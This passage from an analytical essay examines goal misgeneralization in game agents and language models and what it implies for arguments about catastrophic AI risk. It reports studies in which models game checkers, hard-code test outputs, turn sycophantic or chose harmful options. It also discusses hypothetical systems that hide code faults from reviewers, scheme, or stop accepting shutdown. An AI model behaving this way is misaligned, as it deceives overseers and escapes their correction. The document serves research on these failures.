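The evidence for separate storage is also mixed in the other two agents. In the maze network, researchers have identified channels that track the cheese's position, and they can edit these channels while leaving the mouse able to navigate. But they haven't located what makes the mouse go to the cheese once it has that information. The Heist network uses the same channels for every target.

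These results support retargetability more than the coin test does, because the mouse and the Heist agent changed course without retraining. However, the Heist agent had practised reaching all three keys and the gem, and the mouse had practised going to cheese. None of the edits gave an agent a new kind of goal, such as avoiding cheese or visiting every dead end.

The edits to the mouse also worked best near the route it usually took. The mouse's skill may be tied to its old target, like that of the successor agent in the corridor, or the edits may be too weak to overcome its tendency to go to the corner.

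Researchers could test this by making the same edits in the mouse trained with the cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 region. If the edits worked about equally well throughout that region, the original mouse's narrow training would be the most likely reason for its limits.

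## Whether language models show the same pattern

The game-playing agents could pursue only the few targets their training had covered. A language model takes its task from the text it receives, so it can write a poem in one conversation and fix a program in the next. Language models therefore seem a good place to look for skills that can serve many goals. But when a language model misbehaves, the cause may not be goal misgeneralization, as it was for the CoinRun agent.

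A result must meet three conditions to show the same pattern. First, the training feedback must have been correct, as it was in CoinRun. Second, researchers must measure the model's competence separately from its success at the intended task, since training can also make a model worse at everything. Third, they must identify the wrong target precisely enough to predict the model's behavior when that target and the intended goal lead to different answers.

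### A model that asks "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues included an early example in their 2022 paper. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten sample dialogues. In each, a user asks for the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, and the computer asks for both values and then gives the answer. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied "6".

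The ten samples serve as training here, although Gopher's weights never changed. The example meets the three conditions because all the samples were correct, Gopher could do the arithmetic, and "ask at least one question before answering" describes what it did. Gopher asked a question even though the prompt also told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. But the example doesn't favour either reading. Gopher may have had the goal of asking a question, or it may have copied the format of the samples, in which a question always followed the user's request.

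Shah and colleagues are less sure about a second example. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet the model gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps few training questions were harmful, so giving an informative answer earned good ratings throughout training. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, and one of the model's developers guessed that ratings of answers to harmful questions were noisy. Without knowing whether the feedback was correct, we can't count this as goal misgeneralization.

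### Goals in the prompt and standing tendencies

Gopher's odd goal came from its prompt, and a different prompt would have given it a different goal. In this sense language models are clearly retargetable, since a user can change the instructions without changing the weights, and the model uses much of the same knowledge for the new task. None of the game agents provided such direct evidence of retargetability.

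A standing tendency is something a model does across many prompts that don't ask for it, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes. Most worries about misaligned AI are about such tendencies. A prompted goal is easy to change, but that doesn't show whether developers could replace a standing tendency without affecting the model's skills, or whether the tendency would override a conflicting prompt.

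EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports an experiment in which capabilities and goals generalized differently. The researchers used coding problems whose checking programs had 26 kinds of known weaknesses. They trained models to exploit some of these weaknesses and tested them on others. Qwen models exploited the new weaknesses significantly more often only when asked to, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked.

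The Qwen models had apparently gained a skill without much tendency to use it, which supports scoring the two separately. But the experiment fails the first condition because the researchers deliberately taught the exploits.

### When the right answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, came much closer to repeating the CoinRun test. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the right answer at option A. They used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, rewarding them for choosing the right option and using the requested format. They trained other copies on the same questions with the options shuffled. The test used 135 new questions, also with shuffled options.

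The correct answer in training was always A, so choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problem. After this training, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the test questions right, where always choosing A would get about 25% right. Without the bias, it chose A 26% of the time and got 82% right. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems.

The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the researchers could check whether a model had solved the problem separately from which option it chose. In one case, a model correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but answered A. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which a model reasoned to the right answer but chose the wrong option. A program checked whether the last number in the reasoning was correct, and another language model judged whether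 the reasoning supported the right solution.

| Model | Always A, number check | Always A, judge | Shuffled, number check | Shuffled, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.6 | 42.7 | 0.2 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.3 | 65.9 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 15.6 | 29.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The two measures give quite different results. A model that always chooses A gets about 75% of questions wrong, so the judge's figure for Qwen2.5-3B implies it could still solve most of them. The number check implies it could solve far fewer. On either measure, though, some models clearly kept a skill that their answers no longer showed.

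This result meets all three conditions, at least for those models. It differs in an important way from the maze, where the mouse used its skill at finding routes to reach the wrong corner. A model needs no arithmetic to choose A. The calculation still appeared on the page but didn't influence the answer, so the model wasn't using arithmetic to pursue the wrong goal.

The order of training may partly explain this. The models first learned to give a letter alone, then to give the letter before their reasoning, and finally to reason before giving the letter. They could have acquired the habit of answering A before the stage of training in which their reasoning could affect the answer. This fits the heuristics reading better than the idea that the models learned a general problem-solving skill but the wrong goal.

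The habit spread beyond maths. On 50 questions from other subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A between 72% and 80% of the time after biased training, compared with 24% to 32% after training on shuffled options. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B. Someone who saw only the results with killing as option A might have concluded that maths training had given the model violent values.

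Another 200 training steps with shuffled options quickly fixed the target in one of the biased models but only partly fixed it in another. On the number check, the retrained Qwen2.5-3B never chose the wrong option after reasoning correctly, but Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing in 70% of samples when it was option A.

These were single questions, not tasks in which an agent takes many steps. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts language models into small grid games, but it studies agents that optimize a proxy reward, so it doesn't meet the first condition. Incidents with deployed agents can't provide the missing evidence either, because the feedback used to train those agents isn't public.

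### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the effect in eight models, each trained separately on 13 narrow datasets. They tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and left out test questions from the same subject area as the training data. If $r$ is the rate of a misbehaviour before training and $r'$ the rate afterwards, their measure is

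$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

For example, a rise from 50% to 70% gives 0.4, because the rate rose by 20 of a possible 50 percentage points. The researchers also measured capability with tests of science knowledge, maths and following instructions. The table shows averages over all 13 datasets, with changes in capability and coherence in percentage points.

| Model | Misbehaviour ($\Delta$) | Capability | Coherent answers |
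|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

In several models, misbehaviour rose a lot while capability scores barely changed. This is some evidence for selective training, but the models may have lost more skill than the scores show, because gains on one test or dataset can cancel losses on another. Most of the models also gave many more incoherent answers. Domingues and colleagues caution that a wrong answer on the hallucination or sycophancy tests may come from lost knowledge.

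Emergent misalignment usually fails the first condition, because the training examples themselves show the model doing something bad. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception. Models trained on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also became more misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not.

The third condition is harder to meet, since nobody has identified one target that all the misbehaviour serves. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models that scored the same on the eight questions most studies use. In 68% of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, so two models with the same score can be misaligned in quite different ways.

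The results are better evidence that tendencies are linked to one another. If a man starts fiddling his expenses and lying to his friends, we learn that the two vices go together in him, but not whether either depends on his skill at accounting. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found signs that such links exist before the narrow training. They could use a model's internal activity on different questions before that training to predict its alignment scores on the same questions afterwards. The narrow examples may therefore strengthen a pattern the model already had, such as the way a careless or malicious character talks, without giving it a new goal.

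### Reward hacking that spreads

A model can also pick up bad tendencies by reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how its trainers score it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to override the program that checked their answers. On a different set of coding problems, where they couldn't do this, they wrote solutions that recognised the visible test cases and returned the expected outputs. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits. For Qwen3-8B, the overall rate of hacking on these problems rose from 3% to 17% during reinforcement learning.

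Reward hacking can spread between less similar tasks too. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, even though sycophancy wasn't rewarded. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

A defender of separability could argue from this that a model that overrides a checker in one task, hard-codes answers in another and flatters the user in a third may have one goal, a high score, and use whatever skill achieves it. But these may also be separate habits that earlier training had already linked. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could give the model a high score for doing something that doesn't resemble cheating. A model whose goal is a high score should do it, whereas one with a set of cheating habits might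 not. In either case, the original reward was flawed, so none of these experiments meets the first condition.

Studies also disagree about how far misbehavior spreads beyond reward hacking. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model that hacked its coding tasks and then sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, and claim only "some" emergent misalignment in their title, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes hacking that didn't lead to such serious misconduct.

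A model may learn to cheat even from training examples that contain no cheating. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test case, and told it to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. They kept only the honest solutions, removed the instruction to cheat, and trained the model on these examples. It then cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind.

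The solutions were honest, but half of the written reasoning mentioned the test cases, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. Training reinforced that reasoning along with the final answer. The researchers say this isn't goal misgeneralization, because the training and test problems came from the same source and the examples made the intended behaviour clear. But the result fits Turner's view that training strengthens whatever led to an answer. One commenter replied that the experiment shows this only for reasoning the model writes down, since training could produce the same final answer through a different process inside the network.

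### Inoculation prompting

In the last group of experiments, researchers try to teach a model a skill without the bad habit that comes with it. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths questions, written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would learn both traits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it after training, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. An instruction to use capitals had the opposite effect. Tan and colleagues call this technique inoculation prompting.

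Their explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model. Suppose a model answers in Spanish with probability $p$, and let $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Training on a Spanish answer lowers the loss $L = -\ln p$, and the push on $z$ is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = 1 - p.$$

The push is 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01, but only 0.01 when an instruction has already raised $p$ to 0.99. For the same reason, practice on the made-up word "wint" barely changed Bullinaria's reading network. Inoculation can therefore leave a tendency mostly unchanged even if the network doesn't store it separately from anything else.

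Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four settings. In one, they trained Gemma 2B on greatest common divisor problems in which a user proposed a solution and the model learned to praise it, confirm it and work through the problem. The user was always right in training, so the feedback was always correct, but the model also learned to confirm wrong solutions. The researchers measured its skill separately, on problems where the user proposed no solution.

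Wichers and colleagues describe the training data as misspecified in all four settings, but the sycophancy setting meets the three conditions. It resembles CoinRun fairly closely, with agreement in place of the right-hand wall. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced the sycophancy and lowered skill only slightly. This is good evidence for selective training, since the model saw the same solutions either way. It doesn't show whether the model had a goal of agreeing or a habit of it. The method is also sensitive to wording, since changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

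In another setting, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in training and low ones in the test. Inoculation recovered most of the accuracy that models otherwise lost. The ratings were correct here too, but a single accuracy score can't separate a model's skill at judging reviews from its reliance on the word. In the remaining two settings, the training data contained code that cheats and toxic replies, so the examples themselves were bad.

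Tan and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment. Models trained with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in their prompts still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. Writing insecure code is itself an unwanted trait, so this result separates one bad tendency from others and bears only indirectly on whether skills and goals can be separated. Some ordinary prompts about writing code could still bring out the wider misbehaviour, and the researchers suggest that inoculation may have taught the model to show the trait only when something in the context triggers it.

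The surprise explanation also has a gap. In the emergent misalignment experiments in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted trait before training, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. Wichers and colleagues found that none of their prompts made a Qwen model cheat on code before training, although some worked well during training. A prompt could still make cheating less surprising without making it common enough to appear in a sample. To test this, researchers would need to compare the probabilities the model gives to the training answers with and without the prompt.

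## What the results add to the argument for catastrophic risk

Shah and colleagues start from the worry that a highly capable AI system with an unintended goal might find that it could achieve that goal better by disempowering humanity. They present goal misgeneralization as one way such a system could come about, even if its designers had rewarded exactly what they wanted. The argument has three steps:

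1. AI systems' capabilities will carry over to situations very different from their training.
2. In those situations, the systems' goals may no longer match the intended ones.
3. A capable system may therefore pursue a wrong goal competently, which can do much more harm than incompetence.

The agent that followed the wrong-order bot did worse because it was competent. It ended with a heavily negative score, while an idle or random agent would usually have scored 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent agent can only cause accidents. The CoinRun agent is a milder case, because all it loses by going to the wall is the coin.

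Suppose, for example, that reviewers reward a coding assistant whenever they accept its code, and in training they accept all the good code and reject all the bad. The assistant could learn the goal of writing good code or the goal of getting code accepted. While it is too weak to fool a reviewer, both goals lead to the same behaviour. A more capable assistant with the second goal might discover that it can hide faults where no reviewer will look.

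### Why capabilities might generalize further than alignment

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that AI systems will by default keep their capabilities in new situations but not their intended goals. He predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI system becomes able to master fields like physics and bioengineering without having been trained for its most impressive feats. He expects its alignment (its tendency to do what its designers want) to fail at the same time.

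He imagines a developer that trains its systems in many games and simulations. The systems learn to follow objectives given in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions well. Then one system becomes far more capable. It still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, as it was trained to do, but it no longer accepts being shut down.

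Soares's explanation is that systems learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, so training keeps pushing them towards general competence. The goal a system pursues with this competence is a "free parameter", and nothing pushes it as strongly towards what the designers want. Calling the goal a free parameter amounts to a claim of retargetability, because the same competence could serve any goal. Better reasoning may even undermine the training to accept shutdown, since a system can achieve little once it is shut down.

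His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky bases a similar argument on feedback. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, quotes his claim that "reality hits back" at wrong beliefs. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects them. But if a system's goal agrees with the intended one in every training situation, there is no error to correct, even if the two goals differ greatly in other situations.

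*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* extends the argument to what happens after training. Suppose a model has picked up a false rule that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with 2. When it uses a wrong answer in a program that models a bridge, the program works badly, and the model has a reason to look for the mistake. Now suppose the model has learned to value both being nice and making people depend on it. It may notice the second desire, but it will use its existing desires to decide whether to change that one, and there will be no failed calculation to show that the desire is a mistake.

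The essay also argues that trainers often reward the wrong behaviour without realising it. For example, a model with real empathy might spend time in training wondering whether maths problems are the best use of its effort, and lose out to a model that just solves them. This may well be a serious problem, but the CoinRun result can't support this argument because it concerns flawed feedback.

Soares's main evidence is the comparison with human evolution that Langosco and colleagues also draw. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms instead of trying to pass on as many genes as possible. This is a single case, and people disagree about what it shows. According to *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think that humans have stayed reasonably close to evolution's "goal", since they still have children and have not died out. Evolution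 is also too different from AI training for detailed comparisons, according to the review.

### Whether a game agent can test the asymmetry

The CoinRun test can't show which errors a system would correct after training, because the agent didn't learn during the test and didn't need any new skills.

The training levels contain the asymmetry Yudkowsky describes, since the agent lost its reward when it mistimed a jump but never for ignoring the coin. But the researchers created this asymmetry by putting the coin at the end of every level. They could have done the same to a skill by putting a red post beside every buzzsaw, so that an agent could jump at the posts, ignore the buzzsaws and lose no reward.

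Two of the agents that Shah and colleagues studied come closer to a test. One of them followed a bot that was going in the wrong order, and kept following it despite being penalized. This looks like a failure to correct its goal, but its weights were fixed, so it could respond to penalties only in ways it had already learned.

The tree-chopping agent kept learning and eventually corrected its behaviour. This fits the view in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* that a wrong goal persists once the trainers' supervision ends, because the agent was still receiving the correct reward. It also shows that feedback from the environment can correct a goal when someone has tied the reward to the right outcome. However, the correction can come too late, as it did in the version where the trees died out permanently.

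These experiments better support another claim in the argument, that a system which keeps discovering new things creates its own distribution shift. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* stresses this claim and gives the example of humans inventing contraception and video games. The agents trained on short episodes in Monster Gridworld created a tiny shift of this kind when they destroyed the monsters, and they then went on collecting shields. Their training contained the information they needed to avoid this, since apples had earned them rewards and shields never had.

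### Better planning towards the wrong outcome

The planner that Ngo and colleagues describe, with one learned model to predict outcomes and another to score them, gives the argument its clearest form. A simplified version shows how better prediction can do harm. Suppose it aims for the outcome $g$ that its reward model rates highest, reaches $g$ with probability $q$, and otherwise achieves nothing. If $R(g)$ is what the outcome is really worth to the designers, the expected result is

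$$q\,R(g).$$

Better prediction raises $q$. Raising $q$ from 0.2 to 0.9 improves the expected result from 0.2 to 0.9 if the reward model picks an outcome worth 1, but worsens it from −1 to −4.5 if the reward model is biased and picks an outcome worth −5. If the wrong outcome is worth 0, like the wall in CoinRun, better prediction makes no difference. Ngo and colleagues conclude that measures that usually improve generalization may be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong.

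This case assumes that the part that predicts is stored separately from the part that evaluates, so the designers can improve the first without changing the second. Someone could also retarget the planner by giving it a new reward model. Ngo and colleagues extend the idea to single networks that plan towards internally represented goals, meaning networks that consistently choose actions by predicting whether each one will lead to favoured outcomes.

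The argument for danger requires only that training can improve a skill while leaving a wrong target uncorrected. For example, more practice on levels with the coin at the end should make a CoinRun agent better at crossing levels without making it any more likely to pursue coins. It would then get better at pursuing the wrong target, even if its skill and its target shared every connection in the network.

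### Reasons to expect the opposite

On the heuristics reading, an unfamiliar situation should disrupt an agent's skills as well as its goals. Agents have lost their skills when the background or contrast changed. A system in a situation unfamiliar enough to expose its wrong goal might therefore perform too poorly to do much damage. If so, the most alarming case, in which a highly competent system pursues a wrong goal in circumstances unlike anything in training, would be rare.

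Another objection is that goals may generalize better than capabilities. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that judging outcomes is easier than achieving them. The reward models used to train language models are often a small addition to a much larger network. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also assume, to be safe, that it is bad, while a system that is unsure how to act still has to find steps that work.

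*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* gives the example of a super-plague, which its author has no idea how to make but firmly opposes anyone making. People could presumably give an AI system similar preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do.

The main difficulty is that a system can judge well without acting on its judgement. Soares says in advance that he wouldn't find a language model's good answers to moral questions reassuring, because they don't show what the model would pursue if it became far more capable. Millidge concedes part of this. He doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the parts of an agent that act without explicit planning, and he accepts that a reward model may have weak spots that a policy could find by optimizing directly against it.

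The experiments give Millidge's view little support. CoinRun's critic, a kind of judge, had learned to value the wall instead of the coin. Some language models trained on questions whose correct answer was A worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training a model on aligned rather than misaligned documents made a difference in tests close to the training material, but the difference faded in more realistic tests. Still, the critic had only seen levels where the wall and the coin went together. Millidge is thinking of models that learn about human values from huge amounts of text, which should contain many more cases where a proxy and the real value differ.

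### Whether there is a goal to get wrong

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the idea of a free parameter altogether. They are responding to the worry that AI systems will scheme, that is, pretend to be aligned while planning to gain power. One argument for expecting scheming is that many more goals would lead a system to scheme than would not.

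Critics reply that reasoning from the number of possible wrong solutions would also predict that neural networks never generalize. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 problems give wrong answers to most of the others, yet the network learned to add. The number of possible wrong solutions is therefore weak evidence of how likely training is to find one.

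The CoinRun results partly support the view that the bias that helps networks generalize also favours the intended goal. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it, even though countless strange policies would still have fitted the data. But when the coin was always at the end of the level, training favoured the proxy of reaching the end, so this bias doesn't always favour the goal the designers had in mind.

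Belrose and Pope also distinguish "goal realism", the view that a system's goal explains its behaviour, from "goal reductionism", a version of the heuristics reading on which talk of goals only summarises what a system does. They doubt that training would produce a separate goal slot, because the slot would stay useful only if the system were ready to pursue any goal. Such a system must store information that its current goal doesn't require, and it can't take shortcuts that suit only that goal. The successor agent in the corridor took such a shortcut, since its table was easy to learn but almost useless for reaching the side room.

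They add that even a system with an explicit inner objective might not pursue it coherently. For example, a hospital planner might ask a language model for many treatment plans and pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that, if the planner considers enough plans, it will find one that exploits the classifier's flaws, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. This is a good reply to the assumption that more search always makes a system pursue its goal more competently. It applies less well to the planner that Ngo and colleagues describe, which gets better at predicting consequences rather than only considering more options.

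In reply to Belrose's criticism of his report on scheming, Carlsmith says that the arguments he discusses there already assume that the models are goal-directed. He doesn't consider this assumption innocuous, and he defends it elsewhere. Belrose has said that the attack on goal realism was only a fallback, for readers who still accept some version of the counting argument.

Goal reductionism doesn't remove the risk. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots, and say that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in situations they were likely to meet. But a frog in a room full of small black pellets may snap at them, whichever description of its aim is correct. Belrose and Pope themselves say that a major open question is which learned patterns become more influential in situations outside training, and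 the argument about goal misgeneralization is largely about that question.

### Competent harm without separability

A beaver's skill and its goal are hard to separate. The sound of running water prompts it to pile up sticks and mud, and nobody could redirect this skill to building a bridge. The beaver will still block a drain under a road and flood the road, because its habits produce effective dams in many kinds of running water, including some where a dam is a nuisance.

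Suppose an AI system has a routine of this kind. Let $W$ be the situations in which the routine works, and let $M$ be the part of $W$ in which it also does what the designers want. The chance that the system competently does the wrong thing is then

$$P(W) - P(M).$$

A narrow routine might act competently in 30% of situations and do what its designers want in 29%, so in 1% it competently does something they don't want. A broader version might act competently in 95% and do what they want in 90%, which raises that 1% to 5%. The broader version is more useful but competently does the wrong thing more often, even though its skill and its target are still part of a single routine.

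Unfamiliar situations would disrupt both the skill and the target, as the heuristics reading predicts, but only outside $W$. How much protection this gives depends on how broad $W$ is. For the CoinRun agent, $W$ is so narrow that a change of contrast can take the agent outside it. Language models handle a much wider range of tasks, so we can't count on an unfamiliar situation to make them harmless.

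The catastrophe Soares describes would require more than this. A beaver cannot stop people from fencing off the drain, but a system that disempowered humanity would have to overcome opposition from people trying to predict its next move. Very broad heuristics might be enough, but a general planner that could serve any goal would be better suited. Evidence for retargetability would therefore make Soares's scenario more plausible.

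A retargetable system would also offer developers some hope, because they could fix it by changing only its goal. If the skill and the goal are a single habit, they may have to retrain both.

The experiments can justify some concern without settling whether advanced systems will be retargetable, because a system that isn't retargetable can still competently cause harm.

### How often the failure would happen

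Shah and colleagues claim only that goal misgeneralization can occur in practice. They designed three of their five main examples themselves, and a game built to produce a failure is weak evidence of how often the failure occurs elsewhere. The other two, the sphere-visiting agent and InstructGPT, come from systems built for other purposes, but the agent failed only after they replaced its expert bot, and InstructGPT may have been trained on flawed feedback.

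To estimate the rate for a system in use, we would need to multiply three probabilities:

$$P(\text{proxy fails in use}) \times P(\text{system learned it} \mid \text{fails}) \times P(\text{still competent} \mid \text{fails, learned}).$$

The argument depends on three probabilities: that a proxy which tracked the intended goal throughout training later stops tracking it, that the agent then follows the proxy, and that the agent remains capable while doing so. In CoinRun, the researchers made the first nearly certain by moving the coin and kept the third high by leaving the obstacles alone. The experiments are most informative about the second, but the results varied by game. Agents in some games needed far more levels that contradicted the proxy than agents in others before they stopped following it.
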